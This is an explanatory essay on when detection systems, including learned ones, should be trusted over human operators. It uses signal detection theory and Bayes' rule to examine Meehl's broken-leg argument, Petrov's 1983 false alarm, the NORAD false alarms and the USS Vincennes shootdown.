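# Whether learned detection systems can be trusted over human operators, and how that trust could be verified

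## Basic ideas of detection, false alarms and human override

An automated detection system uses data from a sensor or a set of records to report whether a particular thing is present, such as a missile in flight, a tumour in an X-ray image or a gun in a camera's view. Where a mistake would have serious consequences, the report usually goes to a human operator, who can act on it, pass it on or dismiss it. Older systems follow rules written by engineers. Many newer ones are learned detectors, whose rule for raising an alarm comes from fitting a statistical model to example data. Research on when people should trust such a system over their own judgement goes back to the 1950s, in radar engineering and clinical psychology.

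An operator can respond wrongly to an alarm by following a false one or dismissing a true one. The first error may lead to a needless biopsy, a school lockdown or a missile fired at an airliner, and the second leaves the threat unanswered. An operator overrides a system by acting against what it reports or recommends, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when he correctly judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be false. But someone who overrides a machine and turns out right may have had good grounds or may have been lucky, and a single outcome is not enough to tell which. Telling them apart takes some probability theory, most of it simple.

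### Scores, thresholds and the four outcomes

Most detectors reduce their evidence to a single number, a score, which tends to be higher when the threat is present, but the scores for the two cases can overlap. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with glaucoma, an eye disease that usually raises the pressure inside the eye. In its example, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. A reading between 10 and 40 can come from either, so no rule based on pressure alone will sort every patient correctly. The best anyone can do is pick a threshold, say 30, and raise an alarm at or above it. Four outcomes are then possible.

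| | Threat present | Threat absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | Hit | False alarm |
| **No alarm** | Miss | Correct silence |

Two rates describe how the detector performs. The hit rate is the share of real threats that set off an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that do. The false-alarm rate is easy to confuse with the share of alarms that are false, which can be much larger.

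Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. Swets and colleagues give illustrative figures for mammography, the X-ray screening of breasts. If doctors call a woman back whenever her estimated probability of cancer reaches 5%, they might find 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women, who then have a further examination. At a threshold of 2%, they would find 95 of the cancers but alarm 50 of the healthy women. The lower threshold finds more cancers without any improvement in the test itself.

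The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's hit rate against its false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. Changing the threshold moves the detector along its curve, and a better detector has a higher curve. The usual measure of accuracy is the area under the curve, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1.0 for a perfect detector. This area is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen case with the disease above a randomly chosen case without it.

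A 1988 experiment that Swets and colleagues recount shows the benefit of a higher ROC curve. Six general radiologists read 118 mammograms unaided, and months later read them again with a checklist of features and a probability estimate from a statistical rule. The area under the curve rose from 0.81 to 0.87. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, their hit rate rose from 67% to 80%. They could instead have kept the hit rate at 67% and cut false alarms from 20% to 8%. In a referral hospital where 32% of patients have cancer, this would mean 42 more cancers found per thousand patients, or 82 fewer false alarms. If a vendor reports a higher hit rate without the false-alarm rate, the buyer can't tell whether the vendor built a better detector or merely lowered the threshold.

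### What one alarm is worth

Neither rate tells the operator how likely it is that this alarm is real. For that the operator needs the base rate, meaning how often the threat is present among all the cases that the detector examines. Bayes' rule combines the two. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds, before the alarm, that the threat is real, and they come from the base rate. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the threat is real than if it is not. For a plain alarm, it equals the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. The posterior odds are the odds the operator should give the threat after the alarm.

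If a detector catches 99% of real threats and raises a false alarm in one harmless case per thousand, an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 ÷ 0.001, or 990, which is strong evidence by most standards. If one case in a million is a real threat, the prior odds are 1 to 999,999. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of about 1 to 1,010, so roughly one alarm in a thousand is a real threat. Counting cases gives the same result. A set of 100 million cases contains 100 real threats, of which the detector catches 99, and nearly 100 million harmless cases, which produce about 100,000 false alarms.

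The same detector would be right in about ten out of eleven alarms if the base rate were one in a hundred. So no single accuracy figure holds everywhere the system might be installed.

Each further piece of evidence multiplies the odds again. If a second detector with the same error rates also raised an alarm, and its errors were independent of the first detector's, the odds would rise by another factor of 990, to about even. Independence matters a great deal because if a single odd reflection of sunlight can fool both sensors, their alarms are closer to one piece of evidence than two. Swets and colleagues warn that counting the same information twice artificially doubles its weight. If a second detector should have seen the threat but stays silent, the same arithmetic lowers the odds.

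The example also shows why a record of correct overrides can mislead. An operator who dismissed every alarm from this detector without looking would be right about 999 of every 1,000 alarms but would miss every attack.

### Where to put the threshold

If moving the threshold only trades one error for another, the right setting depends on how bad each error is. Signal detection theory, a body of mathematics developed for electronic signals such as radar echoes, gives an exact answer, which Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived in 1954. An alarm is worth raising when its expected value beats that of silence. If *p* is the probability that the threat is real, that happens when

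*p* × (benefit of a hit + cost of a miss) > (1 − *p*) × (benefit of a correct silence + cost of a false alarm)

Replacing the odds *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) with Bayes' rule gives the formula in the form that Swets and colleagues print, here in words:

S = (probability absent ÷ probability present) × (benefit of a correct silence + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (benefit of a hit + cost of a miss)

S is the likelihood ratio at the threshold, the weakest evidence on which the detector should raise an alarm. The first fraction is the prior odds against a threat, so a rarer threat calls for a stricter threshold. The second fraction divides what is at stake when there is no threat by what is at stake when there is one. If threat and no threat are equally likely and being right about a real threat matters twice as much, S is ½, a lenient threshold. If the stakes are equal and one case in three is a threat, S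 is 2.

When the probability of a threat is one in a million and the stakes are equal, S is about a million, and the evidence in the worked example would hardly ever be strong enough to justify an alarm. If the stakes are a thousand times higher when the threat is real, S falls to about 1,000, and the weakest alarms the system should still raise will be false about a thousand times for each time they are true. A sensibly set detector can therefore produce a large number of false alarms.

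The harm a false alarm does depends on the action it triggers. Waking a duty officer does little harm, while launching a counter-attack could hardly do more, so one score may need several thresholds, each for a more serious action. Setting them requires estimates of how often the event occurs and how harmful each kind of error would be. For an event that has never happened, such as a large nuclear attack, the base rate is a guess, and people will disagree about the harms. Swets and colleagues found few attempts to evaluate methods for choosing thresholds, and they criticized computer programs that give only a yes or no based on an unexplained threshold.

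### Detectors that learn their rule

In a hand-written detector, an engineer decides which measurements count and what combination sets off the alarm. A reader can follow the rule, even a bad one, and work out what it would do in a given case. The builder of a learned detector starts from cases with known outcomes and lets a fitting procedure choose the weights. One traditional method adds variables one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improves the separation between positive and negative cases, and stops when further variables add little. Artificial neural networks, the basis of most current image recognition, also fit weights, but they have far more of them and often work directly from the raw image.

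People can read and understand a small rule fitted to data. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, which estimates how likely a released offender is to commit another violent offence, uses 12 variables chosen from about 50 candidates. Anyone who reads the list can see that a diagnosis of schizophrenia lowers the estimated risk, find that surprising, and ask why. A neural network with millions of weights has no such list, so testing is the main way to learn what it will do.

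The simplest test is to fit the rule on one half of the cases and try it on the other. Swets and colleagues found that similar checks with medical images lowered the measured area under the curve by only two or three per cent. They add that accuracy will drop on samples that differ substantially from the original one. Such a difference between the data a system was built on and the data it is used on is now called distribution shift. The violence guide was built on data from men, mostly white Canadians, in one maximum-security hospital. Re-testing on the Canadian files cannot show whether its weights hold for American men and women leaving ordinary psychiatric wards, so this requires external validation, a test on data from places or times that played no part in building the system.

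Every such test also depends on knowing the true answer for each case, and mistakes in establishing it can go unnoticed. If the detector's own output helps determine which cases count as positive, the test partly compares the detector with itself and overstates its accuracy.

Hand-written rules and people can also fail in unforeseen conditions. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, point out that clinicians, too, carry habits from the places where they trained. Their remedy is to tally the formula's hits and misses locally for a few hundred cases, which works in a clinic but not for a threat that may never occur during the life of the system.

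### How operators respond to alarms

People trust detection systems both more and less than Bayes' rule justifies. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output, or its lack of output, over other available evidence. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it leads people to miss problems a system fails to flag and to act on incorrect advice. There is also evidence of it with AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, though its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether the user is accountable for the result.

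The opposite failure is the cry-wolf effect, the tendency to ignore alarms after many false ones. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* credits the term to Breznitz (1983). It also cites a finding by Sorkin and Woods that a person with an alarm outperforms a person alone only when false alarms are relatively few. If this were always true, the lenient thresholds that the cost formula gives for rare disasters would be self-defeating, because the operator would already be ignoring the alarm when a real threat came.

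Frequent false alarms do not seem to make people disregard true ones in every setting. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 alerts warning controllers that two aircraft might come too close. About 47% of the alerts were false, yet facilities with more false alerts did not have more ignored or delayed responses to true ones. Controllers had often acted before the alert came. For the public, the evidence is mixed. About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, and earlier research had linked high local false-alarm rates to more deaths and injuries. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed residents of the south-eastern states and found that the actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether people took shelter. The survey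 relied on people's own accounts of what they do, which are weaker evidence than casualty figures. The controllers' case suggests that false alarms do less harm where operators can check them against an independent view of the situation.

System designers distinguish between a human in the loop, who must approve each action, and a human on the loop, who can stop a system that otherwise acts on its own. Automation bias weakens both arrangements, because people may approve actions by reflex or fail to intervene when they should. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) adds that a clinician who is nominally in the loop may become less able to catch the system's errors over time.

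### Meehl's broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic account of when a person may rightly overrule a formula. His book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared experts' forecasts with simple statistical rules, mostly for success in training, reoffending and recovery from mental illness. According to the count reproduced in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the rule did about as well as the expert or better in all but one of 16 to 20 studies, though Meehl still saw an obvious exception to relying on the formula.

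Suppose a formula gives a probability of 0.84 that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday night, and the forecaster then learns that the professor has broken his leg and is in a hip cast. Nobody would keep the 0.84 estimate. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to include, but in this case the cast determines the outcome. A rare, decisive fact that a person can see and the rule does not use is now called a broken-leg cue. Grove and Meehl concede that these facts can't be dismissed as uncommon, because each may be rare, but there are many kinds, and together they could affect a fair number of cases.

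They object to how experts use the example. The cast has two properties that most supposed special circumstances lack: anyone can verify it almost without error, and its effect on cinema-going is close to certain and does not depend on anybody's theory. A parole board's sense that a prisoner has changed for the better has neither. Bayes' rule shows how strong the evidence must be to reverse a forecast. A probability of 0.84 means odds of 5.25 to 1, so a new fact must be more than five times as probable among people who stay at home as among people who go out. A cast easily meets that threshold. A fact that is only twice as probable among those who stay at home lowers the 0.84 to about 0.72, so the forecast is still that the person will go out.

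Grove and Meehl also argue from 136 studies that compared experts with formulas. The formula was clearly better in 64, the two were about equal in 64, and the expert was clearly better in 8, although the experts had more information in most of the studies. Expert and formula score the same on cases where they agree, so any difference in their overall scores comes from cases where they disagree. If experts were usually right in those cases, they would score higher overall. They generally don't, which means that departing from the formula does not generally improve their judgments. On this account, experts believe otherwise because they remember the errors they caught and forget the ones they introduced.

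The arithmetic is sound, but it proves slightly less than Grove and Meehl claim. In the 64 studies where experts and the formula did about equally well, it implies that departures from the formula were right about as often as wrong. They also admit that many departures may come from experts weighing the ordinary facts inconsistently rather than from special facts. Good broken-leg overrides could be hidden among these. If so, forbidding all overrides would lose the good ones, and it would be better to train experts to follow the formula and to set a high bar for departing from it. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had tested this.

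The 136 studies concern health and human behaviour, and none involves radar screens, which limits how far they apply to alarms. A simple count of right and wrong answers is also a limited measure because it treats all errors as equal. A person who blocks one catastrophic false alarm may be worth having even if that person makes several minor errors. Even within psychology, people disagree about what counts as a "broken leg", a rare fact that justifies overriding a formula. Swets and colleagues mention a patient who threatens a named victim, a fact too rare to appear in the violence formulas, and report that specialists dispute whether the comparison fits.

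### Three positions on who should decide

One view is that a person should always have the final say. The World Health Organization holds this view for medicine, and *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* quotes its principle that "the final decision should remain with humans". The argument is partly about accountability and partly about broken-leg cases, where only a person can notice what the designers left out. The position is harder to defend where automation bias makes human review a formality, or where overrides do more harm than good.

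Others would let the machine decide wherever it is measurably better. Grove and Meehl's evidence supports this view, and some researchers have recommended that a formula replace clinicians' judgement altogether in predicting violence. This approach requires testing the machine under conditions like those of use, including enough real threats for the results to be meaningful, and weighing misses and false alarms by their consequences.

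Swets and colleagues hold that the proper division of work between people and machines varies by setting, and that accumulated evidence about what works best should determine it. In the mammography experiment, radiologists who had the rule's estimate did better (0.87) than the rule alone (0.85), which itself relied on features the radiologists had rated. Within a single setting, the machine could also decide the kinds of cases on which it has a good record, while a person decides the rest. A person or another program would then have to identify those cases before anyone knows the correct answers.

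## The Soviet false alarm of 1983 and the American ones before it

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers in a bunker south of Moscow reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles at the Soviet Union. The officer in command, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided within five minutes that the report was false. People often cite the case as proof that a human should have the last word over a machine. American warning systems had raised similar false alarms in 1960, 1979 and 1980. Engineers wrote the rules for all these systems by hand; none were learned from data. The cases are therefore relevant to learned detectors mainly because they show how unforeseen conditions set off alarms and how people checked them.

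### How sunlight became five launches

The bunker, Serpukhov-15, took its data from Oko ("eye"), a group of satellites with infrared telescopes that detected the hot exhaust of rising missiles. American warning satellites look down on the Earth, where sunlit cloud and snow can resemble a missile's plume. Oko's satellites looked sideways, with the American missile fields near the edge of the Earth's disc, so that a rising missile would soon stand out against black space. The arms-control researcher Pavel Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, describes long, narrow orbits that rose to about 39,700 km and gave each satellite this view for about six hours a day.

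The sideways view also reduced the reflected sunlight that reached the detectors. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) explain in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that sunlight reflected near the Earth's edge must cross a great deal of air, which absorbs much of it. They believe that the detectors admitted only a narrow band of wavelengths, near 2.7 or 4.3 micrometres, where exhaust gases glow strongly and the atmosphere looks dark. The same air hides the missile until it has climbed at least 10 km, so the designers gave up the first minute or so of warning in return for fewer false alarms.

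That night, the sun, a satellite and the missile fields lined up so that high clouds reflected the most sunlight into the detectors. Forden suggests in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that this may have been the first such alignment since Oko entered full service in 1982. Software should have filtered out the reflections, but Podvig reports that it could not handle them properly. The satellites were also unreliable. Only seven of the first 13 worked for more than 100 days, and self-destruct charges that fired when a satellite lost contact with the ground had destroyed 11 of 31 by 1983.

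### What Petrov saw and did

Petrov described the night to David Hoffman in The Washington Post's *'I Had A Funny Feeling In My Gut'* (1999). A red button pulsed and the word "Start" flashed on his panel. The system reported one launch, then more, for a total of five American land-based Minuteman missiles. He had a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other, while another officer shouted at him to stay calm and do his job. More than 30 computer checks confirmed the attack, according to the South China Morning Post's *No Hollywood ending for the man who saved the world*. The checks probably all used the same satellite data, in which case they added little evidence that the attack was real.

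Petrov had to evaluate the data and report to the warning system's headquarters. Headquarters reported to the general staff, who would consult the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. Accounts differ on what Petrov passed on. Forden writes that he refused to send the alert to his superiors, while Hackaday's *the false alarm that nearly sparked nuclear war* (2021) says he reported a malfunction. Petrov told Hoffman that a single launch report did not normally go straight to the general staff, but these came so fast that the system had already alerted them automatically. By that account, he did not keep the warning from his superiors, but advised that it was false.

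Petrov became certain that the alarm was false only 23 minutes later, when nothing had happened. He had kept no written record, for which investigators later criticized him, so his reasons come from interviews he gave many years afterwards, when he knew there had been no attack. He also called the decision partly a guess. The interviews are therefore weak evidence of what persuaded him at the time, but his reasons can still be judged on their merits.

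### What his reasons were worth

Petrov gave three main reasons for judging the alarm false: nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles, ground radar showed no attack, and the system was new and "raw". Bayes' rule shows how much each reason could support that judgment. The probabilities below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

Suppose the chance of an American attack on any one night that autumn was 1 in 100,000. A Soviet officer could have justified a higher figure, because Soviet pilots had shot down a Korean airliner a few weeks earlier and Andropov feared a surprise attack.

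The system's newness affects how strongly an alarm indicates an attack. Petrov had worked on Oko from the start and believed the authorities had rushed it into service. If he expected it to catch nine in ten real attacks but to report a false attack once in 1,000 nights, the likelihood ratio of an alarm was 0.9 ÷ 0.001, or 900. That would raise the odds of a real attack to only about 1 to 110.

His superiors had told him many times that a first strike would be massive. Suppose that one in 50 real attacks and half of all false alarms would appear as about five launches at that stage. The likelihood ratio is then 0.02 ÷ 0.5, or 1/25, and the odds of a real attack fall to about 1 to 2,800.

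The radar evidence was weak when Petrov made his decision. Ground radar cannot see over the horizon, and Forden and colleagues estimate that the satellites would have detected a launch tens of minutes before the radars did. The radar screens would have been blank at that point with or without an attack, so their likelihood ratio was close to 1. After 23 minutes, blank screens were much stronger evidence against an attack. If the radars would by then have missed one real attack in 20, the likelihood ratio was about 1/20.

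The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a system with a much better record, which raises a false alarm of this kind only once in 100,000 nights, or about 270 years.

| Odds that the attack is real (illustrative) | New system | System with a good record |
|---|---|---|
| Before the alarm | 1 to 100,000 | 1 to 100,000 |
| After the alarm | 1 to 110 | about even |
| After seeing only five missiles | 1 to 2,800 | 1 to 28 |
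| After four minutes of blank radar screens | 1 to 2,800 | 1 to 28 |
| After 23 minutes of blank radar screens | 1 to 56,000 | 1 to 560 |

With the more reliable system, the same warning of five missiles would have meant a 3% to 4% probability of attack. A false alarm would still have been more likely, but an officer might well have hesitated to advise his superiors to ignore the warning. The system's good record would also have given him less reason to look for faults.

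Forden raises a harder case, in which the sunlight had produced hundreds of apparent launches. If nine in ten real attacks and one in ten false alarms looked like that, the likelihood ratio would be 9. The odds of a real attack would then be about 1 to 12 with the new system, so its alarm would still probably be false, but about 8 to 1 with the reliable one. An officer using the reliable system who reasoned correctly would have confirmed an attack that was not happening. It helped Petrov that he knew the system's faults and that its error happened to look implausible.

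An alarm that shows only a few missiles can still be dangerous. In 1995 Russian radars misidentified a scientific rocket from Norway as an American Trident missile. A single missile was alarming because one nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere could have blinded the radars before a larger attack.

### What software could have used

A program could have used all three of Petrov's reasons. The Soviet system already took some account of the number of missiles, since it automatically forwarded warnings of a salvo but not of a lone launch. Engineers could have programmed it to compare that number with the expected size of a first strike, although an enemy who learned of the rule could try to evade it with a small attack. They could also have given the program the radar data and the time at which each radar should start to detect missiles, and adjusted the weight of an alarm to the system's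 track record.

The sun's position would have been even more useful. Astronomers can calculate it years ahead, so a program could have required stronger evidence whenever reflections were likely. It could also have compared the reporting satellite's data with data from any other satellite that had the same missile fields in view, which Oko's overlapping orbits were meant to allow. Engineers rewrote the filtering program after the incident.

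So Petrov used ordinary facts that the designers had left out, rather than a broken-leg cue in Meehl's strict sense, and he did so without knowing what had caused the alarm. That ability is harder to program than any of the facts. Training a detector on data from Oko's first year of service would not have removed the difficulty, because the data would have contained few or no examples of this alignment and none of a real attack.

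### The American false alarms

On 5 October 1960, an American radar at Thule, Greenland, reported a massive Soviet attack with 99.9% certainty, according to *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015). The radar had picked up echoes of its own pulses from the Moon, which was rising over Norway. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so a calibrated radar would be wrong in only one of every thousand such reports. The designers had presumably calculated the figure without considering the Moon. A learned detector can likewise be wrong despite a high confidence score when it meets something absent from its training data.

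The alarm of 9 November 1979 looked far more convincing than the one Petrov faced. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes unmistakable signatures of a full-scale Soviet attack on screens at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) and other command posts. The size of the attack gave nobody a reason for doubt. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) quotes an account by Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, of the calls to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. The first call reported about 250 missiles and the second 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when a third call told him that other warning systems showed no launches.

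By then ten fighters had taken off, and the president's emergency command aircraft had left without him aboard. The cause was test software that simulated a Soviet attack and had somehow reached the live display. The press blamed a misplaced training tape, but NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

The alarm of 3 June 1980 was easier to doubt. At 2:26 in the morning, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more, and then none. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), traced the fault to a chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to other command posts. NORAD had no display of these outgoing messages. It tested its lines by continually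 sending a message in the same form as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the failing chip changed some of the zeros to 2s.

Bomber crews started their engines, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. Within minutes, all the command posts concluded that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different posts were receiving different figures. The fault returned three days later, while NORAD was trying to reproduce it.

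Hart and Goldwater also counted how often officers had to judge ambiguous signals. From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine conferences on sensor readings or changes to the sensors, and another 147, about two a week, on detections that might threaten North America. Only four events led to the next level, a threat assessment conference, which brought in more senior people such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. One was a real launch in a Soviet training exercise, another was an old rocket body falling from orbit, and the other two were the alarms of November 1979 and 3 June 1980. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors, counts five because it includes 6 June. No event reached the final level, which would have brought in the president.

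Because a doubtful signal could trigger a telephone conference without bringing anyone closer to a launch, the sensors could stay sensitive.

### Confirmation by a different kind of sensor

The American system relied on two types of sensor that depend on different physical effects, an approach Hart and Goldwater call "dual phenomenology". Infrared satellites detect a missile's burning motor, and radar tracks the missile or warhead itself, so something that causes a false alarm in one is unlikely to cause one in the other.

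If satellites detect 99 of every 100 large attacks, the absence of an alert cuts the odds that one is under way by a factor of about 100. Forden and colleagues judged in 2000 that the American satellites' most important service had been to show leaders that nobody had launched missiles.

The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 arose in the computers and communication lines that handled the sensor data, not in the sensors, and officers identified them as false by checking what the sensors were reporting. Strategic Air Command received data directly from the satellites and from the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles, as well as processed data from NORAD. Before June 1980, its duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. Afterwards, in most conditions, he had to compare the direct and processed data first. A second sensor offers little protection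 if both sensors' data pass through the same faulty equipment before reaching the operator.

Petrov had no useful second sensor in the first few minutes. In 1984 the Soviet Union began to place Oko satellites in geostationary orbit, where they stay above one point on the equator and view the missile fields from another angle. Sunlight would rarely cause a false alarm in the older satellites and the new ones at once. But both groups were of the same generation, so they could share other faults. Radar gives more independent confirmation, but it arrives much later, when leaders may have only minutes left to decide.

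### Remembering the successful overrides

In all these incidents, the people who disbelieved the alarm were right, but this is weaker evidence for human judgement than it seems. Neither country has ever come under nuclear attack, so an officer who dismissed every alarm without looking would have the same perfect record as Petrov. To distinguish good judgement from a habit of dismissing alarms, investigators would need to know how officers respond to real attacks, or at least to exercises they believe are real.

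Hart and Goldwater came close to this problem when they asked whether the crews could have handled a real attack if stray data had come just before it. They saw confusion even after the crews had recognized the error, but still concluded that the "total system worked properly" because people had corrected the machines. GAO, however, said in a 1981 report that the false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis, and it testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

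According to the National Security Archive's summary, the political scientist Scott Sagan thinks that officials learned too little because they blamed a cheap chip or the wrong tape instead of the design of the organization. The same false alarm during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis could have drawn a more dangerous response. His objection applies to any record of successful overrides, because success in fairly calm conditions may not carry over to a crisis.

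The well-known cases may instead understate how often trained crews sort out bad data, because hundreds of correct but undramatic decisions at routine conferences made no one famous. The counts show that such decisions were common, but not how many real attacks the crews would have recognized.

### How much depended on Petrov

Petrov could not launch anything, and several levels of command stood between him and a decision to retaliate. Podvig (2003), in *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch*, argues that the Soviet Union never made launching on warning its main plan. Its military wanted the warning system to detect a massive attack, and expected enough weapons to survive a small one. If Podvig is right, a report of five missiles would probably not have led to a launch even if Petrov had called it genuine. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that no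 decision to launch could rest on a single source, though Russia had an interest in presenting the system as safe.

Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command, thought the danger was much greater. He believed that if Soviet leaders had been told of an attack and had only a couple of minutes to decide, they would have chosen to retaliate. Nobody has published a reliable account of what happened at the top of the Kremlin that night, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

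The levels of command above Petrov were also not fully independent safeguards, because his superiors depended on the bunker to interpret the satellite data. If he had confirmed the attack, each of them would have found it harder to object. His judgement removed a real danger, but the claim that he alone prevented a nuclear war assumes that everyone above him would have failed to stop one.

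## Air-defence crews that shot down the wrong aircraft

The officers who doubted the nuclear warnings of 1979 to 1983 could hold a conference or wait for a radar to confirm the attack. The crew of a warship or a missile battery may have a minute or less, and they expect to be hit if they wait too long. American crews in this position shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, a British and an American jet in 2003, and another American jet in 2024. Engineers had written these systems' rules by hand, so the lessons for learned detectors come mostly from how the crews used the machine's data and how little other information they had to check it against.

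All these crews relied partly on identification friend or foe (IFF). A ship or battery sends a coded radio signal, and a transponder on the aircraft replies automatically in one of several modes. Only friendly forces can reply correctly in the encrypted modes, so a correct reply is strong evidence of a friend. Any aircraft can reply in Mode III, the open mode that civil air traffic controllers use. A missing reply is ambiguous, because the aircraft could be an enemy or a friend with a broken transponder.

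### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight across the Persian Gulf from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a system of long-range radar, computers and displays that lets a crew track many aircraft at once. Aegis recorded the airliner's movements on tape second by second, along with the buttons that operators pressed. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team compared the tapes with the crew's testimony in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Aegis supplied height, speed, course and transponder codes, but the crew had to identify the type of aircraft themselves.

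The crew of USS Vincennes had reasons to expect an attack. The ship had opened fire on Iranian gunboats four minutes before the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that fighters also used. Iran had just moved F-14s there, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July weekend. After an Iraqi aircraft attacked USS Stark by mistake in 1987, the Navy had reminded captains that they did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first. Under standing orders, the crew labelled every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown, assumed enemy" until someone showed otherwise.

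A quirk in the IFF equipment soon made the label more specific. The identification operator selected the airliner on his console as it left the runway, but his IFF display showed replies from only one area, which he had to move by hand. He left it near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew towards the ship. Atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals unusually far that day, and a military aircraft on the ground probably replied with code 1100 in Mode II, a military mode. The Navy associated that code with Iranian F-14s, so the operator announced a possible F-14. Aegis recorded only the airliner's civil code, 6760 in Mode III, throughout the flight. A second operator, the tactical information coordinator, challenged the aircraft again and got only a civil reply, but the F-14 label stayed.

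The coordinator and several others then came to believe that the aircraft was diving at them. The tapes show that it climbed steadily until the missiles hit. At 15 nautical miles it was at 11,000 feet, but one operator remembered 7,700. When the first missile left the ship, the airliner was 10 miles away at 12,950 feet and 385 knots, but the identification operator remembered about 7,800 feet and 445 knots. Meanwhile, people in the same room were reading the correct figures aloud, and the crew's radio warnings to the aircraft had given its height as 4,000, 7,000, 9,000 and finally 10,000 feet.

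Some of these memories may have formed after the event. The aircraft passed through 7,800 feet about half a minute after the missiles struck, as it fell into the sea, and Fogarty used this to explain one operator's recollection. But the captain and others testified that they heard reports of a descent before he fired, so faulty memory cannot be the whole explanation.

Fogarty called in a psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening distorts new data to fit without realising it. The coordinator was convinced that he was watching an F-14, and by the end he was shouting his reports. More simply, he may have been calling out the range, which was falling, while his listeners took the numbers for altitude, or he may have confused the two figures on his own screen. Fogarty could not determine which explanation was right.

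Nobody caught the mistake, partly because the large screens in front of the captain showed each aircraft's position, course and speed but could not show its altitude in real time. For that, someone had to read a small panel on a console. The captain's chief adviser on air threats had one directly in front of him and did not check it. He later said he had realized that "data to me doesn't mean anything", because he reacted to people he knew to be reliable. The officer who should have provided a second check was inexperienced, and the tapes show him repeatedly pressing the wrong buttons as he tried to ready the missiles. The crew trusted one another over a machine that was correct, which is the reverse of automation bias.

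One officer on Vincennes jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. On USS Sides, about 18 miles away, an operator judged that the aircraft was carrying pilgrims to Mecca. The captain of Sides decided that it was no threat, though his judgement was easier because the aircraft was not heading for his ship.

### Whether the false altitude mattered

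The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the errors had contributed to the decision to fire. Fogarty wrote that the captain might not have fired if the computer's data had been his only source. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought altitude was unlikely to have been decisive. The first report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision, and a fighter at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still have attacked.

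The disagreement is about a likelihood ratio. If an attacker at that distance is ten times as likely as a departing airliner to be descending, and the airliner is ten times as likely as an attacker to be climbing, then the false report of a descent would have multiplied the odds of an attack by 10, while a true report of a climb would have divided them by 10. A captain who began with even odds would have put the probability of an attack at 91% after the false report and 9% after the true one. Crowe's argument is in effect that an attacker might well have been climbing too, in which case neither report should have changed the odds much.

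The captain's earlier actions give Fogarty's view some support. He had permission to fire at 20 miles but held off because his ship had detected no radar signals from the supposed fighter. He was still responding to evidence against an attack, so a correct altitude report might have made him wait longer.

The captain's other evidence was weaker than it seemed. The aircraft did not answer radio warnings, but an airliner's pilots are busy after take-off and were probably not listening to the emergency channel. The captain was also suspicious because the aircraft was about three miles from the centre of its air corridor and the airliners he had watched kept to the middle, but the corridor was 20 miles wide. More than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf area each week, and the last confirmed Iranian air attack on a ship had been five months earlier. The gun battle did make an F-14 more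 likely, since Iranian fighters had taken off during a similar clash in April. But each of these clues also fitted an airliner, and even together they were not strong evidence of an F-14.

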